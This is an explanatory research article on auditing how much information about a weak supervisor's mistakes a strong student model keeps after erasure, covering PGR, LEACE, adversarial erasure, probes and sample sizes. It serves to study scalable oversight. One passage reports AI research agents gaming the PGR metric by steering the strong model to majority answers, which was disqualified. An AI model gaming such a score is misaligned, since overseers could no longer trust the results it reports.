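# Auditing how much supervisor information a student model retains after erasure

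## Weak supervisors, strong students and erasure

In machine learning, weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model trains only on a less capable model's answers and becomes more accurate than that model. Researchers study it as a small-scale stand-in for a problem they expect with future AI systems, in which people will have to supervise models whose work they can't fully check. Such supervision will contain mistakes, and a model trained on it may learn either the task its supervisor had in mind or to predict what its supervisor would say, mistakes included.

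Erasure is a possible remedy for the second outcome. An erasure method changes a model's internal activations, or the training that produces them, to stop anyone from reading a chosen piece of information out of them. Engineers developed these methods largely for fairness (for example, to remove traces of gender from a model that scores job applicants), but the same methods could in principle remove the information in a model that helps predict its supervisor's mistakes. An auditor has to check whether they have done so, which is harder than it looks because a method can defeat the test used in its training and still leave the information in the model.

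### The three-step experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, working at OpenAI, set up an experiment that later work has largely kept.

1. They fine-tune a small pretrained language model on the true answers to some task. This is the weak supervisor. It then answers a fresh batch of questions, and those answers, right or wrong, are the weak labels.
2. They fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone.
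3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on the true answers, or clean labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model could do with perfect supervision.

From the three scores they compute the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

In an invented example, the test set has 10,000 yes/no questions, half with the answer "yes" and all with clean labels. The supervisor gets 80% right, the student 85% and the ceiling model 90%. PGR is then (85 − 80) / (90 − 80) = 0.5, so the student has closed half the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and its own potential.

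Real values vary a lot. When Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used GPT-2 to supervise a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, the supervisor scored 64.7%, the student 77.9% and the ceiling 93.4%, which is a PGR of 0.46. On a reading-comprehension set the same pair, with an extra loss term meant to help, ended at 62.2% against the supervisor's 64.9%. That is a PGR of −0.11, so the score can go below zero. (It also depends on the underlying metric. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on open models and saw a positive PGR on 21 language datasets, put a ranking measure, ROC AUC, into the formula instead of accuracy, so its values and the accuracy-based ones aren't directly comparable.)

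Later work has tried to maximise PGR. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, spent seven days tuning earlier methods by hand on a chat-preference dataset and reached 0.23; a team of nine AI agents then reached 0.97 within five days. The agents' best method carried over to mathematics (0.94) and less well to coding (0.47), according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). A production-scale attempt on Claude Sonnet 4 brought no gain distinguishable from noise. Some agents also found ways to score well that had nothing to do with the supervisor. One noticed that the most common answer to each maths problem was usually correct, and told the strong model to pick that. The researchers disqualified such entries, but they show a limitation of PGR, which measures how accurate the student became and not whether that accuracy came from the supervisor.

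### Learning the task or learning the supervisor

Perfect imitation gives a PGR of exactly 0. In the invented example, a student that reproduced all 10,000 of the supervisor's answers would also reproduce its 2,000 mistakes and score 80%, making the numerator zero. Yet this student would do best on its training objective, which rewards only agreement with the weak labels. Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels would produce perfect imitation.

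In practice it usually doesn't. One explanation, from EleutherAI, is that although the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's crude rules than for the truth, a large pretrained model starts with a strong prior towards the truth, which limited fine-tuning doesn't overcome. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that the amount of data can matter even without such a prior. Their teacher and student are both linear regressions of the same kind, and the student beats the teacher only when the number of teacher-labelled examples is in an intermediate range. With too few examples the student lacks signal, and with too many it picks up the teacher's noise. They prove this only for linear models, but they cite distillation experiments on language models in which additional teacher labels eventually hurt the student too.

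Today's experiments may also understate how much supervisor information future students will retain. Burns and colleagues warn that pretraining gave their strong models little exposure to the kinds of errors small models make, whereas future models will be pretrained on vast amounts of human writing and will probably predict human errors easily. Finding little supervisor information in a student trained on GPT-2's labels is therefore only weak evidence that a student trained on human graders' labels would retain little.

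This worry predates the experiment. Theorists use the term "human simulator" for a model that answers as its human overseer would. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest on getting models to report what they know, include a strategy close in spirit to erasure, which trains the part of the system that answers questions to be useless for predicting what the human will believe. The idea is that a simulator of a person has to contain something like a description of how that person thinks, and somebody could look for that description.

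Most students will presumably be a mixture, and Burns and colleagues did find their students repeating some of their supervisors' errors. PGR can't show the proportions. The invented student makes 1,500 mistakes. If all of them are among the supervisor's 2,000, it has copied three quarters of the supervisor's errors. If none are, it has corrected every one of the supervisor's errors and made 1,500 new ones. In either case the student scores 85% and has a PGR of 0.5. To tell such cases apart, an auditor needs a variable for the supervisor's mistakes themselves. This variable, E (for supervisor error), is 1 on items where the weak label differs from the clean label and 0 everywhere else, so the example has 2,000 ones and 8,000 zeros.

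### Representations and probes

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, typically thousands long. The list a layer produces for a given input is the model's representation of that input at that layer. Nobody can interpret these numbers by eye, so researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from the frozen model's representations of many items. If the probe does better than chance on items it hasn't seen, the representation carries information about the label. The simplest probe is linear, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of the numbers with a threshold. EleutherAI fitted probes to layer 16 of the 32 layers in Llama 3 8B, and found that middle layers worked slightly better than early or late ones.

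A model's outputs may differ considerably from what a probe can read in its representations. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on clean labels over a set of language tasks. On the pretrained large model the probes averaged 72%, against 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on clean labels. When they first fine-tuned the model on the *weak* labels and then trained the probe on clean labels, it reached 78%, noticeably better than the weakly trained student's own answers. Training on flawed labels had made the truth easier to read from the model, but the student's answers didn't fully reflect this. There is no obvious reason why information about the supervisor's mistakes couldn't likewise be present in a representation without showing in the answers, so an audit has to check both.

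### Two families of erasure

*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), a paper on the private information that leaks from language-model representations, describes the two main approaches to erasure: adversaries used during training, and projections that remove directions from the activations.

A hiring model shows how the adversarial approach works. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) an encoder turns each input into a vector; one small network on top predicts the hiring score from that vector, and a second one, the adversary, predicts gender from the same vector. Between the encoder and the adversary sits a gradient reversal layer. On the way forward it does nothing. On the way back, when training sends its corrections down through the network, it flips their sign, so the very update that makes the adversary better at detecting gender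 pushes the encoder to make gender harder to detect. For a weak-to-strong student the first network would predict the weak label and the adversary would predict E:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\max_{\psi}\;\big[\,L_{\text{task}}(\theta,\phi) - \lambda\, L_{\text{adv}}(\theta,\psi)\,\big]$$

Here θ, φ and ψ are the parameters of the encoder, the task network and the adversary, the two L terms are their prediction losses, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The method doesn't fit this setting perfectly, because a weak label is the clean label flipped wherever E is 1. The task term therefore rewards the student for reproducing the supervisor's mistakes, while the adversarial term penalizes it for holding information about where they are. Even when training succeeds, the encoder has only hidden that information from the one adversary used in training. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey,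 describes the removal as often incomplete, since probes trained afterwards can still recover the attribute.

A projection leaves the model's weights alone and edits its activations. The best-known method comes from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, in *LEACE* (the name abbreviates "least-squares concept erasure"). One collects representations for items where E is known, measures how each coordinate varies together with E, and subtracts the part of every vector that does:

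$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

In this formula, μ is the average representation, W rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance, P keeps only the directions that covary with E after the rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes/no variable like E, there is one such direction. After the edit, the average representation is the same for items the supervisor got wrong and items it got right, which is enough to prevent any linear probe from beating a constant guess. The rescaling makes the edit as small as possible, and the edit is computed directly from the formula, without an adversary or a training loop. To cover an entire network, Belrose and colleagues apply it to each layer in turn.

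Both approaches need clean labels on some items, because they need to know E there. Fairness researchers usually know the attribute they want to remove, but Burns and colleagues describe weak-to-strong training as a harder kind of debiasing, in which the bias is unknown. Anyone with clean labels for every item would train on them, so erasing E makes practical sense only when there is a small trusted sample, which the audit and the erasure will have to share.

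### Readable, used, consequential

After an engineer erases E from the student, an auditor can ask whether E is still readable from the student's representations, whether the student uses E, and whether that use changes the result. These questions are easy to confuse, but their answers can differ.

The audit tests readability first because a negative result can end it early. Belrose and colleagues argue that a model can't use a concept unless its hidden states carry information about it. So if no probe of adequate power predicts E, the model can't be using E. It is hard to say how much power is adequate, though, and "no linear probe" is a much weaker finding than "no probe". A positive result doesn't establish that the model uses E, because a model can carry information that its output doesn't reflect. Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever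 the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and simple probes still recovered the correct answer from the middle layers when the output was wrong.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by erasing it and measuring how the model's behaviour changes, so erasure is a measuring tool here as well as the treatment being audited. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of model behaviour, erases a concept with LEACE and takes the concept's effect to be the difference between the model's predictions before and after. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) prompted a Llama model to answer true/false questions honestly or to lie, then erased linear information about truth from five layers at a time. Accuracy fell most when the erased layers were 19–23 or 25–29, presumably because the model relies on the information there.

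Removing information that the student uses may not change its score. If removing the leftover trace of E from the invented student changes 100 of its 10,000 answers, 50 from wrong to right and 50 from right to wrong, its accuracy is still 85% and its PGR still 0.5, even though the student was using the trace. Conversely, the student's error can change when the supervisors' accuracy does not. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) constructs two situations in which the weak supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the largest component of the supervisors' error lies in a direction the student can represent. This is a two-dimensional toy example, but it shows that the supervisors' accuracy alone is not enough to predict the damage to the student.

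### Where the evidence comes from

As of December 2026, there is no known published study that erases supervisor information from a weak-to-strong student and then tests for readability, use and effect on the result. The nearest work uses probes for other purposes. EleutherAI fitted probes to the pretrained strong model, before any weak-to-strong training, to filter or replace bad labels, and mostly did worse than with ordinary training. One of the methods that Wen and colleagues' agents found, with a PGR of 0.75, scores each training example partly by how well a probe can predict its weak label from the strong model's frozen representations, and keeps the top half. This measures readable supervisor information, but before training, and it keeps the predictable examples, whereas the aim of erasure would be to suppress the predictable errors.

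So the evidence for an audit has to come from four neighbouring lines of research. Most experience with erasure and its failures comes from fairness research, which erases attributes such as gender that exist independently of any supervisor. Interpretability research supplies the removal experiments, but mostly on models that no weak supervisor trained. Research on distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, deals directly with inherited mistakes. In *ErrOPD* (2026), for example, a teacher cut lists short after the seventh item in 2.25% of its samples. One common training objective passed on about half of this habit to the student within 42 training steps, while a student trained with another objective made the error in none of 6,400 samples. But the error was planted on purpose, which makes it easier to track than the scattered mistakes of a real weak supervisor.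 Weak-to-strong research has the students and mistakes that an audit needs, but so far it has studied imitation by comparing answers, in students from which nothing had been erased.

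## Choosing what to measure, the comparison models and the data splits

### Why the weak label is the wrong target

A probe trained to predict the weak label from the student's representation can be accurate even if the student retains no trace of its supervisor, because most weak labels are correct. Suppose the supervisor in the invented example mislabels 1,000 of the 5,000 true "yes" items and 1,000 of the 5,000 true "no" items. A student that represented the truth perfectly, and nothing about its supervisor, would still let a probe predict the weak label 80% of the time.

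Bits make this exact. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip, and an event with probability p has an uncertainty of

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The supervisor answers "yes" to half the items, so its answer carries H(0.5) = 1 bit. Given the clean label, the only remaining uncertainty is whether the supervisor got the item wrong, which happens 20% of the time and so has an entropy of H(0.2) = 0.72 bits. The clean label therefore accounts for 0.28 bits of the weak label, and E accounts for the other 0.72.

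Erasing the weak label instead of E would seriously reduce the student's accuracy. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a limit on classifiers whose answers are statistically independent of a group attribute such as gender. If the share of true "yes" answers differs between two groups, the classifier's error rates on the two groups must add up to at least that difference. Here the weak label defines the groups. Among items that the supervisor answered "yes", 80% have the true answer "yes"; among items it answered "no", 20% do. A student whose answers are independent of the weak label answers "yes" to the same share p of both groups. It is wrong on at least |0.8 − p| of the supervisor's "yes" items and at least |p − 0.2| of its "no" items, which add up to 0.6 or more. Because the groups are the same size, the student's overall error is at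 least 30%. However capable it is, it can't score above 70%, which is ten points below its supervisor, and its PGR is at best −1.

Probes also pick up whatever correlates with their target. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a linear probe trained to separate two classes by the widest margin can put weight on task features even when the concept's own features are enough to classify perfectly. They also tested null-space projection on three text datasets and a synthetic one. This method repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the direction the probe uses. The more the concept correlated with the task, the more task information the projection destroyed, until the task classifier did no better than chance. A weak label that agrees with the clean label 80% of the time is likely to cause the same problem.

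### Errors within each true class

Fairness research has a way around the limit. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, require independence only among items with the same true answer. They train against two adversaries, one for the true "yes" items and one for the true "no" items, and each adversary tries to predict the group. A perfect classifier satisfies this condition, so the lower bound on the error vanishes. (It isn't free in practice: on an imbalanced real dataset their method still cost accuracy.)

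For an audit, the corresponding target is the information that the student's representation Z carries about the weak label W, for someone who already knows the clean label Y. Anyone who knows Y can work out E from W, and W from E, so

$$I(Z;W\mid Y)=I(Z;E\mid Y)$$

and the auditor can probe for E.

To measure this quantity, the auditor balances E within each true class. The sample includes all 1,000 errors on true "yes" items and 1,000 correctly labelled items drawn at random from the same class. The auditor does the same for the true "no" items, which makes 4,000 items in total. A constant guess scores 50% on this sample, whereas always predicting "no error" would score 80% on the original mix. Within the sample the clean label carries no information about E, so a probe that beats 50% must be using information other than the clean label. Balancing raises the uncertainty in E from 0.72 bits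 to 1 bit, but a representation is independent of E within each class after balancing if and only if it was before.

Balancing E over the whole sample isn't enough if the errors are split unevenly between true "yes" and true "no" items. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 errors fall on true "yes" items. If an auditor matched the errors with 2,000 correct items drawn at random from all the data, those would include, on average, 875 "yes" items and 1,125 "no" items. A probe that could read only the true label, and predicted an error on every "yes", would be right on 65.6% of the sample. The auditor would report a large trace of the supervisor even though there was none.

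The probe also needs access to the clean label. E is the exclusive-or of the weak and clean labels, so a student's representation could fully encode the weak label while a probe trained on that representation alone failed to predict E. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a general method, which is to train one probe on a baseline alone and another on the baseline joined to the representation, then take the difference in performance. If the baseline is the clean label and the sample is balanced, the baseline probe can only guess, so the difference is the joint probe's margin over chance. With linear probes it is better to train one probe per true class, because adding the clean label as another input only shifts the probe's threshold. Within the "yes" class, an error means that the weak label is "no", which a linear probe can read directly.

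### Why zero is out of reach

Zero information about E looks like a natural pass mark. In the textbook sense of "information", though, a student can't reach it.

A weak supervisor is a fixed program, so unless it samples its answers at random, it gives the same answer every time it gets the same question. If every question also has one true answer, E is a function of the question's text. Burns and colleagues make the related observation that their supervisors' errors, unlike uniform label noise, depend on the item. This dependence makes the errors harder to correct for, but it may also allow a probe to predict them.

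The student's activations, in turn, preserve the question's text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, gives different prompts different final states with probability one, both at random initialization and after any finite number of training steps. It also reports billions of comparisons on six language models, none of which found two prompts that shared a state, and gives an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from the activations at one layer. There are exceptions, such as models whose numbers have been rounded coarsely. An invertible mapping destroys no information, and from this principle *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the representations in BERT, an early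 language model, hold exactly as much information about any property of a sentence as the sentence itself does. By the same argument, a student's representations hold exactly as much information about E as the question's text does. Removing one direction out of several thousand probably doesn't change this, because two prompts would merge only if their representations differed in that direction alone.

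So textbook information can't distinguish an erased student from an untouched one, or either of them from a printout of the questions. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a similar puzzle. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but an eavesdropper without the key can't use any of it. They therefore measure information relative to a predictive family 𝒱, which is a stated set of predictors, for instance all linear classifiers:

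$$H_{\mathcal V}(E\mid Z)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[z](e)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to E)=H_{\mathcal V}(E\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(E\mid Z)$$

Here f[z](e) is the probability that predictor f assigns to the actual value of E after receiving the representation z. The entropy on the left is the average log loss, in bits, of the best predictor in the family. Usable information is how much the representation reduces that loss, compared with the best prediction the family can make without it. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. The family must also let a predictor ignore its input, so that usable information is never negative.

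Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through processing. Decrypting a message makes its information usable to the reader, and a later layer can similarly turn a nonlinear encoding of E into one that a linear probe reads easily. Zero linear information at layer 10 therefore doesn't guarantee zero at layer 20, which is a good reason to erase at every layer, as Belrose and colleagues do with LEACE.

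With the clean label added, the audit's target is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to E\mid Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(E\mid Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(E\mid Z,Y)$$

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call this usable conditional information, and show that two representations can appear different under a restricted family of predictors and identical under a more expressive one. Whether information counts as erased also depends on the family, so a result of 0.02 bits means little unless the auditor names it. Researchers disagree about which family to choose. Pimentel and colleagues would always use the best-performing probe, since it gives the tightest estimate of mutual information. Hewitt and colleagues reply that mutual information is the wrong quantity to estimate, because a code that gave each sentence a unique serial number would have as much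 of it as BERT's representations.

### The difficulty confound

A student can have usable information about E that didn't come from the supervisor, because supervisors tend to fail on hard items and capable models represent how hard an item is.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models and recovered human difficulty ratings for competition mathematics problems with a rank correlation of about 0.88. Larger models did better. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, probed models after they processed a problem but before they wrote any of the answer. The probes reached 0.83–0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40–0.64 for the model's own success rate. Much of the human-difficulty signal is in the surface text, since a weighted word count reached 0.72–0.74 without a language model. Question length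 alone reached only 0.15. An auditor can easily run the same two text baselines on E.

A model can also carry information about another model's failures without having trained on that model's answers. *LLM Router* (2026) uses the activations of an open model that has processed a prompt to predict whether a different, possibly closed, model will answer correctly, so that each question can be sent to the model most likely to get it right. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of science questions along with the answers of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, focusing on errors that Qwen repeated every time it was sampled. A probe on Llama's activations separated Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.874 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), against 0.825 for a probe on Qwen's own activations. The signal would probably be weaker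 in an audit, because Llama was shown Qwen's answers, whereas a student under audit gets only the question. Still, an auditor who saw this result might well have concluded that Llama had been trained on Qwen's labels, which it had not.

Difficulty doesn't fully explain a model's errors, though. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B kept giving the same wrong answer. Some errors are specific to one model, and an erasure method should remove information about those.

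Trying to remove difficulty as well would be a mistake. Zhao and colleagues showed that if a representation is independent of the weak label within each true class, then any classifier built on it is exactly as accurate on the items the supervisor got wrong as on the items in the same class that it got right. Suppose the ceiling model in the invented example is right on 97.5% of the items the supervisor labelled correctly and on 60% of the others, for 90% overall. To meet the independence condition, the model would have to become much better on the hard items or much worse on the easy ones. Erasure adds no new knowledge to the model, so it would most likely make the model worse on the easy ones.

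### Three comparison models

The auditor therefore has to know how well a probe predicts E from models that learned nothing from this supervisor, and how well a probe predicted E from the student before the erasure. The numbers here are invented, and each is the accuracy of a newly trained probe on the balanced sample.

| Model | Fine-tuning labels | Accuracy on E (invented) | What subtracting its score removes |
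| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained model | none | 62% | difficulty and wording that the model represented from the start |
| Clean-trained student | clean | 65% | difficulty and wording, plus anything gained by learning the task |
| Student before erasure | weak | 74% | everything the student held; the drop measures the eraser's effect |
| Erased student | weak | 67% | – |

The pretrained model is the easiest comparison because it needs no extra training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) set a precedent for examining it by measuring how similar supervisors were to their untouched students, over 12 model pairs and 15 language tasks, to see whether similarity predicts the gain from weak-to-strong training. The pretrained model alone is too lenient a baseline for an audit. Lugoloobi and Russell found that the difficulty signal in a small mathematics model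 strengthened during reinforcement learning, as its test accuracy rose. A student could therefore move from 62% to 65% by getting better at the task, and the auditor would wrongly attribute the rise to the supervisor.

The clean-trained student deals with that. It is the ceiling model in the PGR formula, so most weak-to-strong experiments will already have one, but here it should train on the same items and with the same settings as the audited student, and differ only in its labels. In the table, the erased student scores two points above it, and that difference may be residual information. An eraser that pushed the score well below 65% would be removing things that a model with perfect supervision also represents.

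Auditing the student before erasure lets us measure how much the eraser removed, here seven of the nine points by which the student exceeded the clean-trained one. It also lets us check that the audit can detect supervisor information. If this student had also scored 65%, we could not have learned anything about the eraser from a low score after erasure.

Plain subtraction can hide leftover supervisor information. If erasure blurs the student's representation of difficulty but leaves some information about the supervisor's particular mistakes intact, the two effects could cancel and put the erased student at exactly 65%. Conditional probing avoids this by giving the probe both students' representations and measuring how much better it does than with the clean-trained student's alone. The choice of method can change the conclusion. When Hewitt and colleagues subtracted a baseline built from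 the input words, information about parts of speech seemed to decay in the later layers of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. When they conditioned on the baseline, only the part already available from the input words decayed. However, conditioning doubles the length of the probe's input, which makes the probe easier to overfit. Finite data can also badly distort such differences. Pimentel and colleagues estimated BERT's gain over simple word vectors at −0.13 bits for Turkish parts of speech, although in theory the gain can't be negative.

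All three comparisons are harder to interpret when the supervisor is human. The pretrained model may already predict the graders' errors, so subtracting its score would remove the information the auditor is worried about. In that case the auditor should report the unsubtracted score next to the difference, although the unsubtracted score will include difficulty, which can't be cleanly removed.

### Splitting the labelled items

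Neither the supervisor nor the student should have trained on the audit items. A supervisor is usually more accurate on its own training data, and its errors there aren't typical. A student may have memorised the weak labels of its training items, which is different from representing the kinds of mistake its supervisor makes.

The remaining items have four jobs to do, and no item should do two of them. One workable division of the invented example's 10,000 items is:

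| Job | Items | Supervisor errors | Items after balancing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fit the eraser | 2,000 | 400 | 800 |
| Train the probe | 2,000 | 400 | 800 |
| Validate (choose layer and settings) | 1,000 | 200 | 400 |
| Test | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The eraser needs its own items because LEACE's guarantee against linear probes is exact only on the data used to fit it. A linear probe trained on those same items would detect nothing even if the erasure failed on other data. The eraser's sample also needs the same class-by-class balance as the probe's, or errors that are uneven across classes will make it remove some of the truth along with E. Unlabelled items can help estimate the eraser's rescaling step, which uses no labels, but the rest requires clean labels.

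Validation items are needed mainly to choose among a model's many layers. *Legible Failures* (2026), a study of probes that recover the right answer when a model gives the wrong one, picks the layer on a validation fold because picking it by test accuracy would inflate the result. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) excluded one of their own older plots because it had this fault. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) probes for the difficulty of planning problems with otherwise strict controls, but it selects each model's layer by its error on the held-out tasks, so its scores are probably slightly inflated.

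Random splitting isn't safe if the data contain near-duplicates. If the supervisor fails on one question template, and variants of that template are in both the training and test items, the probe can score well just by recognising the template. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) holds out whole base problems, so that no variant of a problem crosses the split, and Ravulapalli and Chadha use separate question templates for training, validation and test. The planning study holds out every item of a task, which may be too strict for the main result of an audit. A supervisor's weaknesses can be specific to a task, and a probe that wasn't trained on the task would miss them, so a score on unseen tasks is better as a supplement. The planning study's shuffled-target control is worth copying unchanged. It permutes the labels at random and retrains the probe, so any score above chance on fresh test items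 points to a leak between the splits.

### How many errors the audit needs

Near chance, accuracy on n balanced test items has a 95% interval of about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{0.25/n}$$

With the 2,000 test items above, that is ±2.2 points. The width of the interval on the gap between the erased and the clean-trained student depends on how often their probes disagree. If exactly one of the two probes is right on 20% of the test items, the interval is about ±2.0 points, so the two-point residue in the invented table is about the smallest this audit can detect.

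Balancing by discarding removes 3,000 correctly labelled test items. If the auditor keeps them and gives errors and non-errors equal total weight, the interval shrinks to ±1.7. Cross-validation, which rotates the items through the splits so that each is tested once, narrows the interval for the balanced 4,000 to about ±1.5, but the auditor then has to refit the eraser and the probe for every rotation.

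Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error of usable information. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the interval takes four times the data, and it grows with the richness of the predictive family. An interval of ±1 point takes about 9,600 balanced test items, half of them supervisor errors. If the supervisor is 80% accurate, finding those 4,800 errors takes 24,000 clean labels for the test set alone. A more accurate supervisor makes fewer errors, so finding the same number takes more labels, 96,000 at 95% accuracy.

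Published probing studies of model errors often use much smaller test sets. The test folds in *Legible Failures* hold between 63 and 178 errors per model. That was enough to find an effect of about 20 points averaged over 14 models, but a balanced test of 63 items would give an interval of about ±12 points around chance. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared two decoders on 250 test trials and found a difference in log loss of 0.096, with an interval from −0.051 to 0.238, so either decoder could be better.

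The split above favours testing and leaves only 800 items to train the probe, whose input has thousands of dimensions. A probe trained on too little data detects less supervisor information than the student retains, which always makes the eraser look better than it is.

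## Training a fresh probe on the erased student

During adversarial erasure, the adversary's accuracy on balanced data usually falls to about 50%. This is weak evidence that E has been erased, because the encoder adapted to that one adversary throughout training.

A hypothetical example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose one coordinate of the representation is positive on items the supervisor got wrong and negative on the rest, and the adversary learns to predict "error" when that coordinate is positive. The reversed gradient then lowers the coordinate on error items and raises it on the others. If it overshoots, the signs swap and the adversary's accuracy falls below 50%. By the time the adversary has learned the new signs, the encoder may have swapped them back. Averaged over the run, the adversary's accuracy is at chance, but at almost any moment a classifier trained from scratch on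 the frozen encoder could predict E perfectly from that coordinate.

### An adversary at 49%, a new classifier at 56%

Later work on this problem usually cites an experiment from Elazar and Goldberg (2018), *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a small recurrent network on about 160,000 tweets to predict either the sentiment of an emoji they had deleted from the tweet or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. An adversary with one hidden layer, attached through a gradient reversal layer, tried to predict the author's race (inferred from dialect and location), gender or age. They balanced the data so that guessing would score 50%. Then they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its output. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and was trained on the same tweets, on which the encoder had learned to hide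 the attribute.

For race in the sentiment model, after 50 epochs, the adversary scored 49.0% and the attacker 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never seen, the attacker did better still, at 59.7%. The other pairs of task and attribute gave similar results:

| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Attacker's lead over the adversary |
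| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 5.0 points |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 9.2 points |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 8.0 points |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 6.9 points |

(The paper lists a lead of 5.0 points in the first row, although 56.0 and 49.0 differ by 7.) The adversary was near 50% in all four cases, so its score did not show that training had removed much more information about race than about gender or age. When Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the encoder's training tweets and tested them on the other 10%, the attackers still reached between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the leakage was not just a failure to generalise beyond those tweets.

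They then tried to build a stronger adversary. For race in the sentiment model, none of the larger hidden layers, from 500 to 8,000 units, worked better than the original 300. For gender the largest layer helped most, and for age the smallest of the larger layers did. Raising the adversary's weight in the loss helped in some settings, but at a weight of 5 the sentiment model could no longer learn its task. An ensemble of five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy on race to 54.8%, while an ensemble of two raised it to 57.4%, and with ten the model didn't learn the main task at all. In a version of the data where race correlated with sentiment, larger adversaries left more information behind than the standard one did. An audit could face a similar correlation if the supervisor's mistakes fall mostly in one true class.

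A year later, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-wrote, partly corrected these results by testing the gender and age attackers on other data. On tweets from the same collection by people who weren't in the training set, the attackers reached 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On other Twitter samples, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, they scored between 48% and 53%, apart from 55.1% for age on blogs. The age attacker for the model without adversarial training scored 67.9% on the original collection but about 51% or less elsewhere. The attackers had probably learned correlations specific to one collection of tweets. Barrett and colleagues say this is a criticism of how the original paper measured bias and doesn't affect its main finding about adversarial training. They didn't retest race,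 where the attacker had done better on unseen tweets.

Later work found the same problem in other fields. Friedrich, Köhn and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records*, trained an encoder to hide patients' details. After ordinary gradient-reversal training, they froze the encoder and trained the adversary for 20 more epochs. The adversary became more than 80% accurate at the task the encoder was meant to prevent. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, predicted the age of mice from gene activity while an adversary tried to recover attributes of each sample. The adversary's loss rose and levelled off during training, as it should, but a plain logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered considerable information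 about the attributes. A stronger adversary usually reduced the amount, but not steadily. They attribute the remaining information to adversaries with too little capacity and to attributes that correlate with the prediction target. The correlation would be a severe problem for a weak-to-strong student, because E is part of the label it trains on.

Adversarial erasure sometimes works. Friedrich and colleagues also tried alternating between training the encoder and the adversary, aiming for an adversary that does exactly as well as guessing. Training the adversary for 50 further epochs on the frozen encoder left it at chance, except when they demanded the strongest privacy, where it always beat chance. Their encoder also added random noise to its output, which may have mattered because noise destroys information that a deterministic network would only rearrange. They also kept training the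 old adversary instead of starting a new one, which is a slightly weaker test because a network can get stuck at weights from which it learns nothing.

### What linear erasure guarantees

LEACE, unlike adversarial training, comes with a proof. Belrose and colleagues proved that three conditions are equivalent. For a yes/no variable like E and a representation X, they are

$$\mathbb E[X\mid E{=}1]=\mathbb E[X\mid E{=}0]\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\operatorname{Cov}(X,E)=0\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\text{no linear probe has a lower loss than the best constant}$$

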